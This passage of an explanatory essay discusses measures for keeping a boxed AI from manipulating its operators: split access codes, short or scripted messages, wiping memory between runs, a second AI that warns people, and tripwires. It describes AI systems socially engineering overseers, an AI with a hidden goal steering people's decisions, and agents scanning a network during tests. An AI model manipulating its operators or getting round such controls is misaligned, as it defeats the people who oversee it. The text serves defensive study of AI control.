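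A rule about approval works only if people follow it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater also suggest shared secrets, which make it impossible for one person to act alone. Suppose a lock's code is the single digit 7. The company gives three people the digits 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 17, and the code is the last digit of that sum. If the people with 4 and 9 combine their digits, the missing one could be anything from 0 to 9, so the code could still be any digit. Real systems do the same with keys far too long to guess.

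If a lock needs three people to open it and one of them is ill, nobody can open it. Companies can avoid this by letting any three of five people open the lock. But if each person independently has a 20% chance of yielding to manipulation, the chance that enough of them yield to open the lock rises from 0.8% to about 6%.

Splitting an access code among several operators restricts only the actions that require the code. It can stop a lone operator from changing the network settings, but not from carrying a disk out of the building.

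### Limiting what the operators read

Operators can also give the AI less opportunity to manipulate them by restricting it to short, slow messages. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that this would remove much of the AI's advantage over human persuaders. It would not make the AI harmless, because with these limits it still changed minds about as well as the coached debaters.

A scripted exchange goes further, because the operator sees only a number or a choice from a list, and it is hard to see how an AI could befriend someone that way. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* recommends automatic tests that report a single percentage. For the strictest containment, Babcock and colleagues suggest asking a few yes-or-no questions and shuffling the answers before anyone sees them.

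For a less strict box, Babcock and colleagues suggest preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers across runs. An AI that remembers nothing from earlier runs cannot build up a friendship over time or recall which attempts at manipulation nearly worked. The operators must not undo this by giving it transcripts of those runs, and they should assume that it can still learn a lot about a person in one long conversation.

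Another AI can also help people resist manipulation. In an experiment with 120 people, Wachowiak and colleagues found that an AI with a hidden goal got its way in 65.4% of decisions, but in only 30.4% when a second AI privately warned participants about manipulation.

None of this does much to prevent mistakes, which call for physical measures such as removing USB ports and searching people at the door. Alarms help only if people respond to them. Babcock and colleagues worry that developers will ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give false alarms. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let tests continue after an alert about agents scanning its network, without any agent having to persuade them. If a machine shut itself down at every alarm and needed several people to restart it, the person on call could not decide alone to continue, but each false alarm would waste hours of work.
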